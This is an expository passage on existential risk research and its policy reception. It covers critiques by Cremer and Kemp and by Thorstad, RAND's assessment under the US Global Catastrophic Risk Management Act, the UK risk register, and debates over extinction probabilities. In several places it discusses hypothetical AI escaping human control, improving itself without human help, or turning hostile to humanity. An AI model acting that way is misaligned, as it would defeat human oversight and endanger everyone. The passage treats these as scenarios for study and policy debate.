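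Cremer and Kemp support the last reform partly because they see humanity's future as a shared project, so researchers need a compelling argument for leaving anyone's views out. They also argue that democracies can limit the harm that precautions do. In 2019 Bostrom argued that if technology ever let small groups destroy civilisation, preventing it might require surveillance of everyone on Earth, possibly with wearable cameras and microphones. His argument was conditional, but Cremer and Kemp fear that governments would ignore the conditions. They cite a study of natural disasters that found more people died where governments had more emergency powers, even after allowing for the size of the disaster.

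The third reason is accuracy. Cremer and Kemp cite theoretical work in which a diverse group solves problems better than a group whose members are individually stronger but similar. The forecasting tournament is evidence against this, at least for surveys. Educated members of the public were far less accurate than experts and superforecasters on questions with known answers, and rewording the question about extinction changed their answers enormously. But they answered alone, and Cremer and Kemp want citizens to deliberate first. Their argument is stronger on which risks are worth taking, because expertise in AI or virology gives nobody special authority on that question.

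Some researchers conceded much of this. The Oxford and Cambridge institutes held a joint workshop in May 2023, and a group of participants then published a *Statement on pluralism in existential risk studies*. They said the field needed a variety of methods and perspectives but did not yet have it, and that they would work towards it. On the podcast Critiques of EA (2023), Cremer and Kemp discussed how effective altruists could make their decisions more democratic and less centralised.

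In their 2021 paper, Cremer and Kemp complained that researchers rarely asked how to stop a dangerous technology because they assumed nobody could. As a counterexample, they cited the 1976 treaty against hostile weather modification, which seems to have curtailed further research. Their criticism has since become less accurate. The scientists who warned about mirror bacteria have called for a halt to work on creating them, and some of the people most worried about AI now want companies to stop developing it before it can improve itself without human help.

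### A high risk makes the future shorter

David Thorstad, a philosopher formerly at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, accepts for the sake of argument that existential risk is high and that future lives count, then asks how valuable it is to reduce that risk. The podcast episode *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk* discusses his work and lists the underlying papers, including "High risk, low reward".

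Suppose each century that humanity survives has a value of $v$, and the risk of extinction is $r$ in every century. The chance of surviving this century is $1-r$, the chance of surviving this one and the next is $(1-r)^2$, and so on. The expected value of the future is

$$v\left[(1-r)+(1-r)^2+(1-r)^3+\dots\right]=v\,\frac{1-r}{r}.$$

At a risk of 20% a century, humanity can expect four centuries' worth of value. If it eliminated this century's risk but later centuries stayed as dangerous as before, it would be certain of this century and could still expect four more, raising the total from four to five.

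Whatever the value of $r$, the gain is one century, and halving this century's risk gains half a century. Cutting the risk by one percentage point gains less when the risk is higher. It gains a century if the risk was 1%, but only a twentieth of a century if it was 20%. Someone who thinks the risk is high in every century should therefore expect a short future and less gain from protecting it.

The most common answer is that the present is unusually dangerous. On this view, which philosophers call the time of perils hypothesis, humanity has acquired the power to destroy itself before learning to control that power. If humanity survives, the risk will fall and the future could be very long. The table shows how the value of cutting the risk by one percentage point changes if the risk is 20% a century for a time and then falls to 0.01%.

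| How long the risk stays at 20% a century | Gain from cutting this century's risk by one point |
|---|---|
| This century only | 100 centuries |
| 10 centuries | 13 centuries |
| 20 centuries | 1.5 centuries |
| 50 centuries, or forever | 0.05 centuries |

So the risk has to fall soon and by a large amount. If it fell only to 1% after this century, the gain would be one century instead of 100. A low risk is possible in principle, since the bounds on natural extinction suggest that humanity faced a risk of at most about 0.1% a century for most of its history. It is harder to say what would return the risk to that level while dangerous technology still exists.

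Supporters suggest that settlements on other planets might survive a disaster on Earth, that a richer society might spend more on safety, and that people might become wiser. Thorstad finds these arguments unconvincing, partly because self-sufficient settlements are a long way off and would offer little protection against a hostile AI that could follow people there. Economic growth can pay for safety, but it also produces new dangers. Some researchers think a well-designed superintelligent AI could remove most other risks within a short time. Thorstad has written separately against the idea that AI will improve itself so quickly.

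His argument would change Millett and Snyder-Beattie's calculation, which assumed that humanity would otherwise last about 1.6 million years. If humanity faced Ord's 1 in 6 risk every century, it would last about 600 years on average. With 10 billion people alive at a time, extinction would mean the loss of about $6\times10^{12}$ life-years instead of $10^{16}$, and every cost in their table would rise by a factor of about 1,700.

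| Model of the risk | Cost per life-year, 1.6-million-year future | Cost per life-year, 600-year future |
|---|---|---|
| Survey | $0.125–$5 | $210–$8,300 |
| Power law | $18–$50 | $30,000–$83,000 |
| Laboratory research | $31–$1,600 | $52,000–$2.7 million |

The survey and power-law results stay below the usual $100,000 benchmark for healthcare, but preventing extinction no longer looks thousands of times better than everything else. Cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point would also save 80 million expected lives among the 8 billion people alive today. Thorstad's argument mainly weakens the claim that the distant future makes extinction risk overwhelmingly more important than other problems.

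### Can anyone test a claim about extinction?

In September 2026, after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and Evan Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10% within a decade, journalists asked how AI would kill everyone. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told CNN in a story carried by Scripps News, "Scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments." Eric Xing, who teaches machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, said that loose talk about a superintelligence was fine in casual conversation, but that legislation needs a chain of physical and measurable evidence.

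Hubinger's estimate shows why the objection is serious. As with the tournament's forecasts for 2100, survival would be weak evidence about whose forecast was right. Humanity's survival to 2036 would favour a forecast of no chance of extinction over a forecast of 10% by a ratio of only 1.1 to 1.

Nate Soares, who reviewed Carlsmith's report and is now president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, told CNN that an AI that improved itself would find strategies people cannot imagine, so the worry was not about any particular method. This makes his claim very hard to refute. Khlaaf pointed out that nuclear facilities are cut off from the public internet, and Xing that making a pathogen depends on getting many delicate steps right in order. These points count against particular scenarios, but not against an AI that would do something else. By the same reasoning, the vividness of those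 scenarios does not support his claim.

Researchers can still test much of what goes into an estimate. Kent and others checked the collider bounds against supernova rates and the composition of the Moon. Experiments on fires could settle part of the dispute about soot, and Hong and colleagues' trial measured how much AI helped beginners in a laboratory. Researchers can check forecasts about the next few years against events, and forecasters have already had to admit that they underestimated AI. Even Soares's argument includes a testable claim, that AI systems will start improving themselves without people's help.

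A model could pass these tests by being right about fires, harvests and the pace of AI, and still be wrong about whether the last communities would survive. Khlaaf's criterion is therefore fair for a confident prediction of extinction, but too strict as a reason to ignore the subject. By the same criterion, nobody could claim that extinction is impossible.

The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of the Cambridge centre, answered an earlier version of the religious comparison in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023). He was replying to commentators who had dismissed extinction from AI as purely hypothetical, and to an editorial in *Nature*. He argued that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it has to be before people can safely ignore it. This is compatible with Carl Sagan's call for higher standards of evidence for apocalyptic predictions, because Sagan was writing about when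 to believe a prediction and Price about when to investigate one. Price's principle sets no probability below which a risk can be ignored, and without one it leads back to Bostrom's enormous numbers.

### Oxford closes, Cambridge broadens

The field's public standing fell in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been one of effective altruism's largest donors. Philosophers who already disliked the movement criticised it more bluntly. Alice Crary describes in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (*Radical Philosophy*) how a modest charitable giving programme grew into a network that directed more than $400 million a year.

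The Future of Humanity Institute closed in April 2024, after 19 years. In a closing statement, its staff blamed growing administrative obstacles in Oxford's philosophy faculty, to which it belonged. They wrote that the faculty had stopped the institute from hiring and raising money in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. By this account, which gives only the institute's side, the dispute was administrative and the faculty had not judged the quality of the institute's estimates.

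The Cambridge centre outlasted it and has moved away from the approach that Cremer and Kemp criticised. That September, SJ Beard, a philosopher at the centre, and Tom Hobson published an anthology of the field's work. Its first two chapters are *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* and *Democratising Risk*. *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* describes a first wave of research that grew out of transhumanism, a second shaped by effective altruism, and a more varied third.

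Hobson had made a related criticism himself in *Existential security* (2023), arguing that the field treats risks as objective facts and has paid too little attention to sociology, social theory and critical studies of security. The article builds on the work of Nathan Sears, who brought ideas from international relations into the study of human survival.

### Into other disciplines

Climate researchers have also taken up the subject. In 2022 Kemp and coauthors, including several climate scientists, published "Climate Endgame", which argued that their colleagues had neglected the worst possible outcomes of warming, including extinction. Two legal scholars responded, and in *Reply to Ruhl and Craig*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) insisted that the process for assessing such risks must be legitimate and democratic. Kemp had made the same demand of existential risk researchers a year earlier.

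Peer-reviewed surveys of extinction research now include evidence from volcanology, ecology and medicine, which often makes the danger look smaller. Volcanologists doubt that any single eruption could kill everyone, and infectious disease contributed to only 3.7% of the species extinctions recorded between 1500 and 2008. But Baum has warned that reassuring bounds on extinction risk based on the survival of early humans do not account for modern societies' dependence on fragile systems such as food supply chains.

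In 2026 *BMJ Global Health* published *Why public health needs to engage with Existential Risk Studies*, which argues that the two fields should work together because both try to protect whole populations and a global disaster would probably worsen existing health inequalities. Closer collaboration could also better prepare health systems. This case does not depend on trillions of future lives or on a precise probability of extinction, so public health researchers can accept it without accepting the philosophy that Cremer and Kemp criticised.

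## Reception in government

In December 2022 the US Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of a much larger defence bill. The Act requires the federal government to assess events that could set back civilisation or end the human species. This is more ambitious than most government disaster planning, which usually covers the next few years and dangers that governments have faced before.

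### What the American law requires

The Act gives the job to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). They must work with other officials, including the President's national security adviser, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of NASA. The Secretary had a year to send a report to four congressional committees, and must send a new one every ten years.

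Earlier drafts would have given the White House a more direct role in the work. The bill that reached the U.S. Congress made the President responsible, with help from a committee of agencies. An amendment submitted to the U.S. House of Representatives (2022) also called for expert estimates of the combined risk from all the hazards.

The department and FEMA commissioned the assessment from a research centre that RAND runs for the government. In the resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024) explain that the Act also requires the government to add a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe to its disaster plans, test the strategy in a national exercise, and revise it based on the results.

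The Act defines "existential risk" as only the potential for human extinction, so a permanent world dictatorship would not count. It defines a global catastrophic risk as one that could "significantly harm or set back human civilization at the global scale", without setting a number of deaths. RAND's team considered a threshold of 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, from a paper written for the United Nations, but pointed out that heart and circulatory disease alone kills more than 20 million people a year. The team therefore looked at deaths together with damage to ecosystems, to governments and economies, and to people's ability to live well.

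### Six hazards and their ratings

RAND published the assessment at the end of October 2024, about ten months after the deadline. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist who reviewed it two weeks later, noted that the law requiring it had support from both parties (Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*). Willis and colleagues reviewed published research on six hazards, asking the same questions about each, and did no modelling of their own.

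| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence | Risk over the next decade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | An object about 3 km wide every 10 million years or so | Geological record and observations of the sky | Constant or falling |
| Supervolcanoes | One of the largest eruptions about every 15,000 years | Clear that they happen, limited on global effects | Constant |
| Climate change | Under 1% for warming above 4 °C | Good for the near term, weaker for later decades | Rising |
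| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80% | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so | Rising |
| Pandemics | No figure | Strong for natural outbreaks, little for laboratory accidents or engineered pathogens | Rising |
| AI | No figure | Few observations and little rigorous modelling | Rising, by an unknown amount |

The figures in the second column measure different things. For volcanoes, the figure is the frequency of eruptions, which is a poor guide to the risk of extinction because *Homo sapiens* has lived through about 13 eruptions of this size, assuming one every 15,000 years. For nuclear war, it is the probability that a war occurs. Only the figure for the largest asteroids, about 1 in 100,000 per century, approximates a probability of extinction, since an impact of that size could wipe out humans and many other species.

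Willis and colleagues gave two reasons for not centring the report on probabilities. For several hazards, there is so little evidence that they would have low confidence in any estimate, including one from a structured survey of experts. They also thought that ranking such different dangers by a single number would hide more than it revealed. They preferred to describe how each disaster could unfold, so that planners could see where to intervene and which steps researchers understand least.

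This makes the report more accurate about the gaps but less useful for dividing a budget. An official choosing between a telescope and a vaccine factory can learn from it what each would do, but not how much risk each would remove. The report also gives no cumulative estimate.

The team was most cautious about the last step, how a catastrophe might lead to the collapse of civilisation or to extinction. It had low confidence here, but noted in a footnote that low confidence does not mean low probability. It had medium confidence about how societies recover from catastrophes, since history offers some examples, and high confidence that extinction would be permanent.

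### Borrowed estimates of nuclear war

The nuclear chapter includes probabilities from the same academic sources that researchers in the field use. It cites Martin Hellman's estimate that the chance of a nuclear war is about 1% a year, with a range from 0.3% to 3%. Over the 77 years to 2100, his central rate implies a 54% chance of nuclear war, and his range implies 21% to 90%. The chapter also reproduces Toby Ord's personal estimate and results from Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 survey and the 2022 forecasting tournament, including the tournament's figures for a nuclear catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

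| Forecasters | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.5% | 0.83% | 4% |
| Nuclear specialists | 1% | 3.4% | 8% |

The specialists' figures imply a fairly steady danger of around 0.1% a year, while the superforecasters' imply that the annual danger falls by almost three-quarters in 2030 and returns to its old level in 2050. There is no obvious reason for that drop, and the middle figure may be a copying error. The entry for Ord contains a clearer mistake. It gives the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war as 0.01%, but his figure was 0.1%.

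Neither slip changes the chapter's conclusion, but both show what can happen when people quote a number without the reasoning behind it. No measurement exists that would expose a wrong probability of extinction, whereas an engineer who misread a bridge's strength by a factor of ten would probably notice that the result conflicted with other measurements.

The chapter's own argument about extinction does not depend on these estimates. It concludes that a war with existing arsenals is unlikely to kill everyone, and then asks how large an arsenal would have to be. In 1976 the physicist Bernard Feld estimated that a one-megaton weapon could spread lethal fallout over about 2,500 square kilometres. Covering the Earth's land would take

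$$\frac{150{,}000{,}000}{2{,}500}=60{,}000$$

such weapons, and even then people in good shelters might survive. The world had about 70,000 warheads at the peak in the late 1980s, but most were far less powerful than a megaton. It now has about 12,000. The calculation treats fallout as if it spread neatly, with no overlap and no gaps, but it shows that the reassuring answer depends on how many weapons states choose to build. The summary table at the front of the report is less reassuring than the chapter, because it says that severe ecological damage from a nuclear war could result in human extinction.

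### AI as an amplifier

Willis and colleagues treat AI differently from the other five hazards because it has no physical effect of its own. They compare it to petrol on a fire. People could use AI to do harm, or its failures could make an existing danger worse. A warning system might wrongly report a missile attack, for example, and a leader might order a real one in response.

They found too little evidence that AI would turn these dangers into a global catastrophe in the period they studied. They call the likelihood of an AI taking control from humanity over a century unknowable, and say there is no compelling evidence that it could happen within 30 years. They write that such scenarios remain "thought exercises in philosophical AI circles".

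That dismissal fits poorly with the rest of the report. A lack of compelling evidence is to be expected for a technology that has not yet been built, whether the danger is large or small, and the team warns in a footnote against reading low confidence as low probability. The judgement also dates from 2024, and forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI since. It still fairly describes the evidence the team had. The chapter cites three surveys of AI researchers, which found median probabilities of 5%, 2% and 5% for an extremely bad outcome, and treats them as a record of opinion in the field.

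The report lists ways to respond to and recover from every hazard except AI, for which it says "not applicable" because the possible disasters are too uncertain to plan for. But some preparations, such as keeping hospitals and water supplies running without computers, would help in many of those disasters. Other researchers have since argued that governments should rehearse for a loss of control over AI as they do for other emergencies. Two members of the report's team, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon, later co-wrote RAND's test of whether AI could kill everyone.

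### A rising trend

The assessment's main finding is that global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably keep increasing over the next decade. It attributes the growing risk of nuclear war to larger arsenals, worse relations between nuclear powers and the decay of arms control. It attributes the growing risk of pandemics to travel, contact with animals and cheaper biotechnology, although better vaccines and detection reduce that risk. The report is not quite consistent on AI. Its table of trends lists the risk as "increasing", but according to the text, uncertainty makes any change difficult to determine.

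Knowing that a risk is rising is of limited use without an estimate of its starting level. Few governments would change their plans if a risk doubled from one in a million to two in a million. But the direction of a risk is easier to defend than a probability, because an analyst can point to more warheads or cheaper equipment without knowing how often either leads to disaster.

Willis and colleagues also describe how the hazards could combine. A pandemic that weakened governments could raise the risk of war, and countries at war would find it harder to cooperate on deflecting an asteroid. This partly provides the assessment that Cremer and Kemp had asked for, but Willis and colleagues do not estimate how much the combinations add to the risk.

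The report says FEMA could use existing methods to start organising responses to regional damage that scientists understand well, such as that from a small asteroid or a stronger hurricane. For other kinds of damage, it recommends more research, more international cooperation and plans that can change as evidence arrives. RAND's list of the lead author's publications, *Henry H. Willis*, includes later reports, from 2025, on how American adults perceive the six hazards and on how well the Department of Homeland Security analyses risk. These reports are not the strategy or the exercise that the Act requires. The next assessment is due in 2033.

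### The British register

The United Kingdom has assessed national risks for much longer, and Covid-19 tested its method severely. In a House of Lords debate (2023), the opening speaker recalled that officials had described the British assessment as a gold standard. Officials had ranked a pandemic among the most serious risks, but they expected influenza and thought a coronavirus might cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, Covid-19 had killed about 211,000 people.

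The government publishes its assessment as the National Risk Register, which scores each risk from one to five for likelihood and for impact. Recent editions cover the next two years for deliberate attacks and the next five for accidents and natural hazards. Officials base each impact score on a "reasonable worst case", the worst version of the risk they consider plausible after excluding highly unlikely ones.

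Each stage of this process leaves out extinction. Officials set aside highly unlikely versions of a pandemic or war, which would include any that killed everyone. The five-year period also makes the probabilities small. Spread evenly over the years to 2100, the tournament specialists' 3% chance of extinction from AI comes to just under 0.2% over five years, and the superforecasters' 0.38% comes to about 0.02%. The lowest score for likelihood covers everything below 0.2%, so both would get a one, as would a risk of one in a billion. The top score for impact has no upper limit, so a disaster that killed a large part of the population would get the same score as one that killed everybody.

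These choices are sensible for a document that tells local councils and hospitals what to prepare for, since no council can plan for the death of everyone in its area. They become a problem when ministers treat the register as a complete list of what could go wrong, because a danger that is unlikely in any five years can be much more likely over a century. A constant 0.19% chance every five years adds up to 3.7% over a hundred years.

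A House of Lords committee, which published *Preparing for Extreme Risks* in 2021, had criticised the system before that debate. Its members included Martin Rees, the astronomer whose 1983 paper with Piet Hut had used cosmic rays to argue that colliders were safe, and the founding head of CSIC, a Cambridge engineering centre. CSIC reports that the committee heard 85 witnesses and received 99 written submissions. In UK Parliament's *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*, the committee calls the government's approach deficient, inflexible, centralised and opaque.

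The proposed remedy, according to the summary in PreventionWeb's *Preparing for extreme risks*, was to shift from predicting separate risks towards general resilience, so that every part of society can respond to whatever happens. Better prediction would have helped with Covid-19, but so would spare hospital beds and a large stock of protective equipment, even though officials were expecting a different virus.

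The government's published reply described work already under way. In *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate*, Rees (2023) said that people were still in denial about newly emerging "mega-threats" and pointed to the world's dependence on fragile networks for food. The researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson argued the same year that national assessments should look further ahead and draw on the public and more outside experts.

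### International bodies

International organisations have adopted the field's vocabulary more readily than its numbers. The UN's disaster-risk office and the International Science Council commissioned a review from two Cambridge researchers (Sundaram and Mani, 2025, in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*) to help prepare a 2023 briefing on hazards with catastrophic or existential potential. The UN office defines existential risk more broadly than the American Act does, including an irreversible end to human development. In 2024 the UN's member states adopted the Pact for the Future, which mentions existential risks. The UN has also set up a panel on the effects of nuclear war.

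The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and backed by about 30 governments, also treats loss of control over AI as a possible outcome whose consequences could include human extinction, but gives no probability. It reports that experts disagree widely about the likelihood, and it lists the abilities an AI would need to escape control and describes how far current systems are from having them. Governments that disagree about the danger can all use this list and check it again when new systems appear, but they cannot use it to determine how much to spend.

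### The case against using the probabilities

Two computer scientists at Princeton, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, think official bodies are right to be wary of these numbers. (RAND's Anu Narayanan is a different researcher.) Their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* argues that a democratic government must justify restrictions to the people it restricts. An expert's estimate of a 10% risk can serve as a justification only if the expert can show a sceptic how they arrived at it. Narayanan and Kapoor identify three ways to do that, and argue that none works for extinction from AI.

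Inductive estimates are based on past cases, and there are no past cases of extinction from AI. An analyst could compare it with the extinction of other species or with the arrival of earlier technologies, but each comparison gives a different answer, and there is no way to tell from the data which is right.

Deductive estimates come from a theory of how the event would happen. Astronomers can work out whether a particular asteroid will hit the Earth because they know its orbit and the law of gravity. Researchers have no comparable theory of how an advanced AI would behave or how society would respond. The six probabilities in Carlsmith's model are his own judgements, although the model looks deductive.

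That leaves subjective estimates, which rest on judgement alone. Narayanan and Kapoor object that these vary enormously between forecasters, and that a good record on ordinary questions does not show skill at judging very rare events. A calculation supports the second objection. Suppose a forecaster gives 1% to events that really have a 0.1% chance. After 100 such questions, most likely none of the events will have happened, but that result is only about 2.5 times as probable if the true chance is 0.1% as it is if the true chance is 1%. It would take more than 300 questions with no event to favour the lower figure by 20 to 1. A forecaster could therefore exaggerate every small risk tenfold and keep an excellent reputation for years.

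The argument is strongest against a law that relies on one estimate, such as a ban that makes sense if the risk is 10% but not if it is 0.1%. It is weaker as a reason to ignore the estimates altogether, because governments can still learn from the forecasters' disagreement that informed people have not ruled the danger out. Some of the objections would also apply to the chance that a nuclear crisis leads to war, which governments have to judge whether or not they can justify a figure.

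### Deciding without an agreed probability

A common reply is that every decision uses a probability, even if nobody states it. If a measure costs $C$ and would prevent a loss of $L$, it is worth its cost when the probability of the loss is above

$$p^*=\frac{C}{L}.$$

A government that refuses to spend $10 billion on preventing a $1 trillion disaster is acting as if the chance of that disaster were below 1%. If it doesn't state a probability, it is still making that judgement, but in a way that is harder for anyone else to check.

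The reply works well for a disaster of known size, but less well for extinction. If each of 8 billion lives counts for $10 million, roughly as American regulators value them, the loss is $80 quadrillion. A $10 billion measure that removed the whole danger would then be worthwhile even if the probability of extinction were only 1 in 8 million. At the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% for AI, removing just one part in 30,000 of the risk would justify the same spending. Supporters of nearly any proposal could claim it would do that, even when two proposals contradict each other. A government needs to know whether a measure would reduce the danger at all, and it can't learn that from a probability of extinction.

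Willis and colleagues recommend choosing measures that do reasonably well across many possible futures instead of the one that does best under a single forecast. Suppose a disaster would do $1 trillion of damage. A government can do nothing, spend $3 billion on general preparations that would prevent 60% of the damage, or spend $20 billion on a specialised defence that would prevent 90%. For each option, the table multiplies the remaining damage by the probability of the disaster, then adds the option's cost.

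| Probability of the disaster | Do nothing | General preparations | Specialised defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1 billion | $3.4 billion | $20.1 billion |
| 1% | $10 billion | $7 billion | $21 billion |
| 10% | $100 billion | $43 billion | $30 billion |

General preparations are the cheapest option in only one row, but they never cost over $13 billion more than the cheapest option. Doing nothing can cost $70 billion more than the cheapest option, and the specialised defence about $19 billion more. People who disagree about the probability by a factor of 100 could therefore agree on general preparations.

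However, choosing which rows to include still requires a judgement about probability. If someone adds a row for a 50% chance, general preparations cost $203 billion and the specialised defence costs $70 billion, so the defence becomes the safer choice. Leaving that row out means judging 50% too high to take seriously. The method therefore needs at least a rough range of probabilities, and people dispute even that for extinction from AI.

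Measures that work well against ordinary disasters may do little to prevent extinction, as Millett and Snyder-Beattie assumed about better health systems. A government that chose measures for their broad usefulness could become much better prepared for the next pandemic while barely reducing the risk of one that causes human extinction.
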